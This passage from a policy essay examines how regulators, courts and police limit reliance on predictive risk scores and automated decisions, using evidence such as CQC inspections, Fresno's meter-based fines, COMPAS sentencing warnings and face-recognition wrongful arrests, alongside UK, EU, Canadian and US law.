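A trust with 150 indicators, five at "risk" and four at "elevated risk", would have a total of 13 out of 300, or an R of 4.3%. That would put it in band 4 of six, where band 1 is the highest risk.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the ratings large specialist teams gave the hospitals after inspecting them. They used 103 inspections of 90 trusts, published between October 2013 and September 2015, and matched each with the trust's latest score before the visit. The table groups the bands as the CQC did.

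| Score before the visit | Rated good or outstanding | Rated requires improvement or inadequate | Share with a poor rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1 to 3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4 to 6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The low-risk trusts did slightly worse than the high-risk ones. The tool was right in 49 of 103 cases, or 47.6%. Predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been right in 82 of the 103.

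The tool did somewhat better at picking out the 13 trusts with the lowest rating, "inadequate". Of the 27 trusts in band 1, six (22%) were inadequate, compared with seven of the other 76 (9%). A difference of that size could have arisen by chance (p = 0.08). If the CQC had visited only the trusts in band 1, it would have missed seven of the 13 inadequate trusts.

Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the tool failed. It gave every indicator the same weight, and trust-wide figures may have hidden problems in a single hospital or ward. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or may have reflected things that no indicator measured. The sample may be biased too, because the CQC may have used other intelligence to decide which trusts to visit early. The result is weak evidence about scores built by other methods, but it shows how badly a score with 150 inputs and an official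 methodology can perform.

This test was possible only because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016, whatever its score. If it had inspected only the high-risk trusts, the second row of the table would have been empty, and the CQC could have cited a 78% hit rate as proof that the tool worked.

The share of sites that fail also affects how much a score can add. About 16% of the Chicago restaurants had a critical violation, so finding them early was worth some effort. About 80% of the hospital trusts had a poor rating, so almost any choice of trusts would have found many problems. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, at longer intervals if necessary, or to choose trusts at random.

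### A backlog of 1,000 businesses

An invented example shows what a council gains and loses when it uses only a score to choose which businesses to visit. Suppose 1,000 new food businesses are waiting for their first inspection, 100 of them would fail, and the council can visit 300 this year. If it chose at random, it would expect to find 30 of the failures. If it visited the 300 highest-scoring businesses, it would find 60.

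The council has doubled its finds and can report a good hit rate of 20%, but the other 40 failures are among the 700 businesses that nobody visits. Even if officers read every file in the top 300 and recorded a careful decision on each, the score alone determined that the other 700 would not be visited. If the council's procedure requires a human check only for the businesses it selects, nobody checks the decisions not to visit the rest, including those that leave failing kitchens open.

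Now suppose the council divides its 300 visits differently:

- 240 go to the highest-scoring businesses, which contain 53 failures;
- 30 go to businesses that officers choose from the rest of the list;
- 30 go to businesses drawn at random from the rest.

After the first 240 visits, 760 businesses remain, including 47 that would fail. Visiting 30 of them at random will find about two failures on average (30 × 47/760 = 1.9). That brings the council's total to about 55 failures, so its officers must find about five more in their 30 visits to match the 60 it would have found with the score alone.

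That is a demanding target for the officers. Five failures in 30 visits is a hit rate of 17%, compared with about 6% among the remaining businesses as a whole. It is also more than the same visits would have found if allocated by score, since the 60 businesses ranked 241st to 300th contain seven failures, or 3.5 in every 30. Officers can do better than the score only if they have information it lacks, such as a complaint, a remark from a licensing colleague or knowledge of the owner's last business.

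If the officers do no better than chance, they find about two failures, and the council finds 57 over the year, three (5%) fewer than the 60 it would otherwise have found. In return, it learns what its officers' judgement adds and what its score misses. I think that loss would be worth accepting if the council were choosing freely, though an outbreak in one of the three missed kitchens would make it much harder to defend.

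### Keeping some visits for a random draw

The random visits are the council's only way to estimate how many failures both its score and its officers miss, but one year of visits is too few for a precise estimate. If two of the 30 businesses visited at random fail, the observed rate is 6.7%, but the 95% interval by the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, runs from about 2% to 21%. For the 760 businesses on the rest of the list, that could mean between 14 and 160 failures.

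The council therefore has to pool its draws over time. With 30 random visits in each of eight rounds and the same failure rate, it would have 16 failures in 240 visits and an interval of about 4% to 11%. Pooling makes sense only while the score and the mix of businesses stay roughly the same. If analysts retrain the model halfway through, the council should analyze the two periods separately before combining them. Several councils that use the same model could also pool their draws and get an answer sooner.

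A computer should make the random draw, since a person asked to pick at random tends to avoid places that are far away or unpleasant to deal with. Officers should not swap a business for a more convenient one, and they should record any that have closed. The same inspectors should make the random visits and the other visits. Judging by Chicago's figures, a council that gave all its random visits to inspectors like the brown group would find almost no failures and conclude that its score missed nothing.

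Insurers face a similar problem when they choose which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk, so a claim with a 20% prediction is four times as likely to be investigated as one with 5%. Simulations suggest that a model trained this way learns correctly over time, but the paper leaves the proof for future work. A council using this method would probably find more failures than with a plain draw, but it would send fewer inspectors to the lowest-scoring businesses, where it knows least, and its analysts would have to correct for the unequal chances. A plain draw is easier to run and to explain to the businesses inspected.

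Some regulators may need to check that they are allowed to choose a small share of inspections at random. According to *Wisdom of patients*, the law requires the CQC to take a risk-based approach to its inspections rather than a random or cyclical one. A small random share is probably easier to defend under such a duty if the regulator records that its purpose is to find out whether the risk score works.

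### The kind of visit

A regulator can also use a score to decide whether a site gets a full inspection or a short one. This is safer than using the score to cancel the visit, because an inspector still goes to the site and can stay longer if something looks wrong. Short inspections can save a lot of time, and businesses with good records welcome the shorter interruption.

As with FDA's one-day assessments, a short visit to a low-scoring site may miss faults, and the clean result can then reinforce the low score. A regulator can guard against this by fully inspecting a random share of the low-scoring sites and comparing the results. It should also let inspectors extend any visit without asking permission, since they will seldom ask for more time if they have to justify every extra hour.

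Similar reasoning applies to checklists that a model draws up for each site. The model can reasonably set the order of the items. If it also removes items, inspectors will stop looking for those faults and recording them, so checks for the most dangerous faults should stay on every list.

### Findings and penalties

Regulators should never use a predictive score to settle a finding. The only argument for doing so is that it saves the cost of a visit, and it would put a violation on record that nobody had observed. Regulators also have to keep the score from influencing what inspectors observe. Chicago did not show inspectors the scores, but Kannan and colleagues point out that an inspector could guess that a restaurant near the top of the schedule was a priority and judge it more strictly. Mixing random and officer-chosen visits into the same schedule makes priority restaurants harder to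 guess.

Automated detection differs from prediction because a sensor measures what a person or business actually did. The case for letting a machine settle a penalty is stronger here, and Fresno, California, tested the idea on a large scale. The city restricted outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week and relied on five part-time inspectors to catch offenders. In summer 2016, 68% of households used enough water during banned hours to count as violators at least once, but hardly any were punished. The city already had smart meters that recorded every home's water use.

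Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, worked with the city on a randomised experiment from July to September 2018 and analysed 88,904 households. They assigned some households to the existing in-person enforcement and others to automated enforcement, in which meter readings triggered warnings and fines. They also varied the size of the fines and, in the automated groups, the hourly water use that counted as a violation (300, 500 or 700 gallons). Under the standard schedule, a household got a warning for its first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and a $100 fine for the third.

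Automated enforcement led more people to obey the rules. The share of households fined rose from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17%, from 3.7 to 3.1 per household per month, and water use fell by about 3%. Cutting fines to a half or a quarter made little difference to water use, but raising the threshold weakened the effect.

It also caused a backlash. The number of customers calling to complain or dispute a penalty was 1,102% higher than under in-person enforcement. The city had to stop issuing penalties for 12 days in August so that staff could catch up with the calls. Wealthier households and heavy water users called disproportionately often, and some council members worried about "Big Brother" policies. The city suspended fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to ban fines based on meter readings. It also lowered the maximum fine, allowed more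 hours of watering and raised the threshold to 400 gallons an hour.

Most of the extra complaints probably came from the extra penalties, since in-person inspectors had punished so few people. But automation itself may have contributed, because among households that received a warning, those under automated enforcement were about 50% more likely to call. This comparison is weaker than the main results because the two methods caught different kinds of household. Some callers also objected to being assigned to a group by lottery, which would not happen in a permanent scheme.

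The meter readings were also imperfect evidence of a violation. The meters could not distinguish indoor from outdoor use, so the city treated any use above the threshold during banned hours as watering the garden. The Wisconsin case in "Making the limit bind" has the same gap between detection and proof. A predictive score is much weaker evidence, because it does not measure anything the business did.

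Adding a human check would have been difficult in Fresno. Browne and colleagues estimate that a citywide scheme would have fined 16,135 households over the summer. Spending 10 minutes on each case would have taken about 2,700 hours, and the city had five part-time inspectors to enforce the rules. With much less time per case, an official could have done little more than approve the fines indicated by the meter readings.

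## When the law treats support as a decision

Under several laws, an official's approval of fines like those in Fresno would not settle who made the decision, and a court or regulator would have to examine what the official contributed. Legislators wrote most of these laws for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, so the laws don't fit inspection well. A regulator that limits the use of a risk score still has to know them, because its guidance can be stricter than the law but not looser.

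### A credit score that counted as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person explicitly consents. An inspectorate would normally need a law that authorises the decision, because it has no contract with the businesses it visits and an owner is hardly free to refuse a regulator's request for consent.

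The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap, because if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the score and the lender lacked the information to do so.

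The EU court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), an online forum on constitutional law, explains that the court relied on the German court's account that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The legal status of the score therefore depended on how lenders used it, and it might not have counted as a decision if they had often lent to people with low scores.

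The UK's food hygiene tool had a similar structure, since the Food Standards Agency supplied predictions without reasons and councils chose whom to visit. If councils had almost always followed the predictions, the reasoning in SCHUFA would have supported treating the agency as a decision maker, regardless of its guidance on using predictions in isolation. But the effect on the business would still have had to be significant, and UK courts may consider EU judgments made after 2020 but are not bound by them.

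In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that automated selection of cases for checking is not necessarily an automated decision under Article 22. One of its examples was software that picks tax returns for an official to check. If the official then examines the return properly, the selection can fall outside the ban. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of automated risk selection by Dutch public bodies, cites this advice.

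The authority took a stricter view of results that a system automatically saves or shares for other purposes without meaningful human involvement. It thought these would quickly have a significant effect, and would then be illegal unless a specific law allowed them. An inspectorate that uses a "high risk" label only to schedule a visit is therefore legally safer than one that also passes the label to the licensing team.

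Some Dutch legal scholars dispute the advice. In a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the government defends it as consistent with SCHUFA. The letter's broad summary of the judgment is that Article 22 applies if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human takes the final decision. Official answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, describe the standards for automated risk selection as still unsettled.

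### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, do not apply retroactively, and replace a general ban with permission subject to safeguards.

The UK version of the GDPR keeps its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its new Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's reliability or behaviour. An organisation may take a significant decision solely by automated means if it informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the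 decision, and gives them access to human intervention. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data revealing ethnic origin. A model that records whether a named owner's restaurant is Chinese or Indian could come close to using such data.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on what makes involvement meaningful. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making) lists several criteria. The person should:

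- review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants organisations to meet these criteria for every decision about a person and to keep a record of what the human did. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as human involvement in its decisions. In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a manager reviews attendance data before warning an employee whom the clocking-in system has flagged as late.

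ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example closest to an inspection queue, a hospital system that predicts each incoming patient's risk and sorts patients by urgency. The ICO classes this as automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement, even though the system only sets the order in which staff see patients. A council that sorts businesses by predicted rating uses the same method, but a longer wait usually does a business owner much less harm than it does a patient.

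The ban on spot checks would create a lot of work for inspectors. The council in the previous section had 1,000 businesses in its queue and could visit 300. If its choices counted as significant decisions about people, officers would have to consider the 700 they left out as carefully as the 300 they visited, or the council would have to give the people affected the legal safeguards. If an organisation cannot tell which people an automated decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

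The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a human set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The food law code's hazard points are more like such a rule than a machine learning prediction is, because the agency fixed the points in advance and an officer adds them up.

This guidance may change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*). The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) said were due to take effect on 12 May. Organisations seem to need the guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

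Criminal enforcement has parallel rules, which matter to councils because they prosecute food offences. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, also covers officials who reconsider an automated decision. Any assessment of whether their involvement is meaningful must consider how far their new conclusion depends on profiling. An officer who answers a complaint by looking at the same score again therefore adds very little.

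### When the business is a person

Data protection law protects living people, so a limited company has no right under it to object to its risk score. Much of business inspection is therefore outside its scope, but sole traders are covered because a sole trader and her business are the same person in law. A prediction that her kitchen will fail an inspection is a prediction about her conduct. If she cooks at home, a model that uses the neighbourhood's characteristics is also using information about where she lives.

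She would still have to show a significant effect. The ICO's examples of legal effects include refusing a licence and imposing a fine. A place in an inspection queue does neither, and a registered food business can usually trade before its first inspection. The visit is a burden, but inspectors could have made it without any score.

The effect can be larger for some owners. If a market refuses to give the sole trader a pitch until she has a hygiene rating, a low place in the inspection queue could cost her a season's income. The ICO lists financial circumstances and reputation as factors to consider, so she could reasonably argue that the effect on her is significant. Her argument would probably be stronger if the council published its predictions.

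Even when these rules apply, they protect the person whose data the model uses. A customer who falls ill after eating in a kitchen that inspectors did not visit cannot use them to complain that the kitchen's risk score was too low. This is a serious gap for inspection, because customers or workers often suffer the worst consequence of a wrong score.

Other legal duties may fill part of this gap. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI (London's local government innovation office) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that many automated decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of human review and transparency under other law.

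### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for the uses listed in its Annex III. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and some kinds of law enforcement, but not choosing which businesses to inspect. Most tools for targeting inspections of restaurants, farms or factories therefore fall outside the list, even if officials always follow them. The education entries concern students' admission and assessment, so a model that predicts a school's inspection grade is probably outside the list too.

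Article 6(3) provides an exemption for systems on the list that resembles a "decision support" clause. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one further condition, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment. The exemption is harder to satisfy than a ban on sole reliance. A score that changes one decision in five materially influences outcomes, even if people settle the other four on different grounds. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

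Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. These duties are not yet binding, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

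The law enforcement entries include some systems that authorities use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. In some countries, breaking a food or labour rule is a crime, and some inspectorates have criminal powers. A model that such an inspectorate uses to profile a named sole trader as a likely offender could be high-risk, but the same model applied to a company would not be.

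Article 5 goes further and, since February 2025, has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The act's recitals distinguish this from using suspicious transactions to analyse the risk of fraud by businesses. A model based on a kitchen's earlier violations would be easier to defend than one based on the owner's background, but an inspectorate with criminal powers would have to check each tool against the ban.

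### Keeping discretion open

English public law applies to decisions about companies as well as people, whether or not a system used personal data. When Parliament gives a public body discretion, the body may adopt a policy for using it but must remain willing to consider a case that might justify an exception. A body that refuses in advance to consider exceptions has "fettered" its discretion, and a court can quash its decision.

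The House of Lords applied the rule in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The ministry gave grants for new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The judges upheld the refusal because a ministry that handles many applications may have a firm policy as long as it listens to anyone with something new to say. Similarly, a council could have a policy of visiting businesses in order of their risk scores if its officers would consider a new complaint about rats and could act on it.

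*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is closer to letting a score decide. The housing minister refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal, finding that he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A council that always follows another organisation's prediction has a similar problem, even if an officer signs each inspection schedule.

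The rule is broad but difficult to enforce. Judges usually give public bodies wide discretion over how they spend limited resources, and few owners will sue over not being inspected. A competitor or an injured customer might have more reason to sue, but would first have to find out how the council had used the score.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official make the final choice. The department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the higher two.

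The directive covers administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and assessments that contribute to those decisions. A score used only to schedule a visit may not be covered, but one that also informs a licence suspension would be. The directive does not cover city or provincial inspectors.

In the United States, federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight, among other duties.

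The memorandum fits inspection better than data protection law does because it counts effects on health and safety whether the business is a person or a company. A model that leaves a dangerous drug plant uninspected could therefore be covered. FDA's ranking of drug plants may not be covered if it only applies rules set by experts, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes such systems. The memorandum does not apply to city health departments such as Chicago's.

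### Duties a score cannot displace

English food law limits a council's use of scores more directly than any of these general rules. The Food Standards Agency warns in the food law code that a council risks a successful legal challenge if it fails to consider the relevant provisions. The agency can also direct a council to comply, after consulting the Secretary of State.

The code sets the timing of first inspections at 28 days or up to three months, depending on the hazard score. A prediction of good hygiene is not a ground for extending either period. The code also requires councils to consider certain information when deciding how often to inspect, including the operator's record, the reliability of the operator's own checks and anything that might indicate a violation. A council that looked only at a prediction would miss any of this information that the model left out. If a council departs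 from its procedures, it should agree the change beforehand and record the reasons in writing.

The deadlines used to be less flexible. The Food Standards Agency's *Review of the Food Law Code of Practice* (2025), a consultation in Wales, describes an earlier code under which every new food business was due a first inspection within 28 days, though guidance allowed councils to postpone low-risk visits that would delay work at high-risk premises. If the same deadline applied to the councils in the 2022 pilot, many businesses in their queues were probably overdue for inspection. In that case, a prediction could only have helped officers choose which late visit to make first.

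A prediction also cannot replace the hygiene rating. In its guidance for councils in England, the Food Standards Agency states that the rating reflects what officers found at the inspection. The scheme is voluntary there, but councils sign an agreement to follow the guidance in full. If a council treated businesses unfairly or misled consumers and would not correct this, the agency could end the agreement and remove the council's ratings from the national website. Under the same guidance, councils should not exempt a business from the scheme solely because of its risk category. In Wales and Northern Ireland the scheme is statutory, and the Food Standards Agency's *Guidance on implementation and operation of the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2024) identifies the act that applies in each.

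The code has a similar rule for the intervention rating, which determines how soon officers return. Officers should normally revise the rating only after a physical inspection or audit. For some businesses at private addresses, they may use other methods, including remote ones, but they must still verify that the business complies.

The Regulators' Code also affects the choice of model. Food authorities in England and Wales follow the code, according to the UK government's *Multi-annual national control plan for Great Britain 2026 to 2030*. Under the code, regulators should recognise a business's compliance record when they assess risk, which is hard to do with a model that leaves out the operator's history.

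Councils must also consider how their work affects equality. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached the same duty because it had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. An officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software.

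### One noodle bar under each rule

The noodle bar from the first section is 180th in its council's queue, and officers can visit 60 businesses a quarter, so it will wait about nine months. Suppose its hazard score is 30 and a market will not give the owner a pitch until she has a rating. She writes to the council to explain this, but the officer sorts the list by predicted rating and takes the top 60 without opening her letter.

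The table applies each rule to that decision. The EU, Canadian and US rows cover a hypothetical public body in the same position there, assumed to be federal for Canada and the US.

| Rule | If a company owns the noodle bar | If a sole trader owns it |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | No protection for the company | Banned if losing the pitch is a significant effect, unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR | No protection for the company | If the effect is significant, allowed only with safeguards |
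| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not on the list | Not on the list, unless the body is profiling her in criminal enforcement |
| Rule against fettering | Open to challenge, because nobody considered the letter | The same |
| Food law code (England) | Late after 28 days | The same |
| Canada's directive | Covered if the ranking contributes to a decision affecting the company's rights or interests | The same test applies |
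| US memorandum | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects safety | The same, and effects on her individual rights also count |

Now suppose the officer reads the letter, checks the noodle bar against other records and has the authority to move it up the queue. She decides that two other visits are more urgent and writes down why. Her decision answers the objection about fettering. It would probably also count as meaningful human involvement, provided she understands what the model can and cannot predict. It does not satisfy the food law code, because the noodle bar is still due a visit within 28 days.

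The council could avoid the conflict by using the hazard score to set each deadline and the prediction only to order visits due at about the same time. The noodle bar would then get its first inspection within 28 days, even if it had the best predicted rating in the queue, as long as the council had enough officers to meet its deadlines.

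## Wording the limit

Few of these laws control the order in which a regulator visits companies, so the practical limit on a risk score is often a sentence in the regulator's own guidance. Anyone who has to write or follow such a sentence can test it with five questions:

- Which decision does it cover?
- What else must the official consider?
- Who has to record that they did so?
- Who checks?
- What happens if someone ignores it?

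The Food Standards Agency's advice never to use its food hygiene tool in isolation left most of these open. Hospitals, criminal courts and police forces have worked under similar wording, and court and police records are detailed enough to show how people applied it.

### A smoke alarm for hospital deaths

England's National Health Service (NHS) publishes a Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) for each hospital trust. The SHMI is the ratio of actual deaths to the number predicted by a statistical model. It counts patients who die in hospital or within 30 days of leaving. The predicted, or "expected", number is based on national averages for patients of similar age and sex with similar illnesses. For example, a hypothetical trust with 1,150 deaths against an expected 1,000 would have a SHMI of 1.15. Statisticians call the result "higher than expected" only if it falls outside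 a range that depends on the number of expected deaths.

The 150 extra deaths in this example are not a count of deaths that better care would have prevented. In *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), NHS Digital advises users to treat a high value as a "smoke alarm" that calls for further investigation, and not to take it immediately as a sign of poor performance. NHS Digital also considers ranking trusts by the figure inappropriate. LSHTM, a London university specialising in public health, reports that a study in The BMJ advised against using this kind of ratio to benchmark hospitals' quality at all. The medical director of NHS England commissioned the study after reviewing 14 trusts in 2013.

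The warning also applies to good results, since a normal or low figure does not prove that care is satisfactory. The Health Foundation, a health charity, describes trusts that answered reports of poor care by quoting their good mortality figures. Guidance on an inspection score needs to cover low scores as well as high ones, because a wrongly low score can lead a regulator to skip the visit that would have exposed the error.

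The warning is weakest on what should happen after the alarm. In a 2017 notice, NHS Digital made the trust responsible for investigating, but the warning sets no deadline or minimum standard for the investigation. A trust could check whether its staff had recorded patients' illnesses correctly, find some errors and stop there. The King's Fund's *SHMI new indicator measuring hospital mortality* also raises the risk that people will use the data but ignore the warnings that come with it.

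### A sentencing score with a written warning

In some American courts, the judge receives a risk score as part of a background report on the offender. COMPAS, a commercial tool, uses data about groups of offenders to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis argued that the judge who sentenced him should not have considered his COMPAS scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, but it limited how judges may use the scores.

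A judge in Wisconsin may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge may consider the score when deciding whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but may not make it the "determinative factor". The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every background report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that lists these limits. The warning also has to tell the judge that:

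- lawyers have invoked the tool's proprietary status to keep the weighting of its factors secret;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge can believe all five points and still not know what to do with the score. She could ignore a "high" score, treat it as "medium" or trust it slightly less than before. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticises the warning for not indicating how strong the objections to the tool are. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin points out that a high score will still make prison more likely if everything else is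 equal, whatever warnings the judge has read. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, dismisses the safeguards as "warning labels".

The duty to explain other factors is stronger because it produces reasons that an appeal court can read. In a concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a judge should also reason on the record about the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

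Even so, Loomis's case shows how easily a judge can satisfy the duty. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the scores. The Supreme Court accepted that the other factors supported the sentence. But Wisconsin's corrections department listed a history of failed supervision among the traits that lead to a medium or high score on the tool's violence scale. The judge may therefore have counted the same fact twice, once directly and once through the score.

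A score can also affect a decision that has enough other reasons to support it. The other factors in a case might justify either three or five years in prison, and a high score could lead the judge to choose five. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand. The judge may have been right, but nobody could test the statement because it was made after sentencing.

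The corrections department had given its own staff a more concrete expectation, predicting that they would disagree with the score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool could not take into account. It encouraged them to override the score in those cases. A manager can compare that figure with the actual override rate, and an office with no overrides in 400 cases would stand out. The figure should not become a quota, or staff will override scores just to reach it.

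### Face-recognition matches as leads

Face-recognition software compares a photo of an unknown suspect with a database and lists people who look similar. Many American police departments have a written rule that such a match is only an investigative lead. Under city policy in St. Louis, for example, the results are considered "nonscientific" and officers are not to use them as the sole basis for any decision.

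Washington Post reporters checked whether police followed rules of this kind for *Arrested by AI* (2025). They identified 75 departments that used the software, 40 of which shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 23 of those departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of the 23, across 12 states, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own department's policy. The wording alone often failed to stop officers, though the 23 departments are not a random sample and the count does not show how often each department made such arrests.

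The reporters also counted at least eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. Basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, would probably have ruled out most of them before the arrest.

One of the eight, Christopher Gatlin, spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A detective investigating an assault on a train platform near St. Louis had run a blurry image of a man, his face partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, through the software, which returned several names, including Gatlin's. Officers then showed the victim a lineup of six photos that included Gatlin's. The victim had a brain injury and had told them he remembered very little. He first leaned towards another man and chose Gatlin only after an officer prompted him. The officers had no other evidence when they filed their complaint.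 A judge later excluded the identification, and the detective agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

Technically, the officers had not relied solely on the match, because they also had a witness. But the software had selected Gatlin because he resembled the attacker, and a witness shown his photo was likely to choose him for the same reason. The lineup therefore mostly repeated the evidence the officers already had.

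Police have continued to make this mistake. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles from Jacksonville and whose time cards showed him at work at the time of the crime. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denied that the facial recognition match was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step known is a photo lineup. In Fargo, North Dakota, an officer supported a match by comparing the suspect's image with a woman's driver's licence and social media photos, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Her bank records later placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

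A facial recognition match can be correct and still lead police to the wrong person. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports a 2026 case in which a sex offender had used another man's Facebook photos on a dating app. The software correctly identified the man in the photos, and officers arrested him. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the database, requires independent investigation before anyone acts on a result. But 221 agencies have access to the system, and the sheriff's office does not run their investigations. The Food Standards Agency had a similar problem when it advised councils that made their own decisions.

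Police in England and Wales also have to treat a match as intelligence and corroborate it. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a 2026 statement from the police inspectorate, reports that less experienced investigators did not always understand this. In a government survey of 779 users of the national police database, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the share among all eligible users could be higher or lower.

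### Detroit's specific prohibitions

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face-recognition match and a photo lineup. He sued, and in June 2024 the city settled, paying him $300,000 and accepting detailed rules on how its officers use the software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that represented him, lists the main terms in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024).

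The settlement closes the gap that the lineup left in other cases. Officers may not hold a lineup based solely on a match, and a match plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. Before requesting a warrant, the detective must document independent steps that establish probable cause without the match or the lineup, and two supervisors must sign off.

Several terms help other people find mistakes. Staff who request or run a search must record the quality of the photo and how many other photos of the person were in the database but did not come up. If the software found only one of a person's six photos, for instance, the match deserves less trust. When prosecutors charge anyone in a case that involved a search, the police must give them these records, which may then reach the defence. Witnesses must not learn that the software picked someone, and a lineup must not include the photo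 that produced the match.

The department also had to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors about any case that had no other evidence beyond a lineup. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The table compares these limits as written. Where nobody is named, a manual or a local procedure might still fill the gap.

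| Limit | Decision covered | What else to consider | Who records | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
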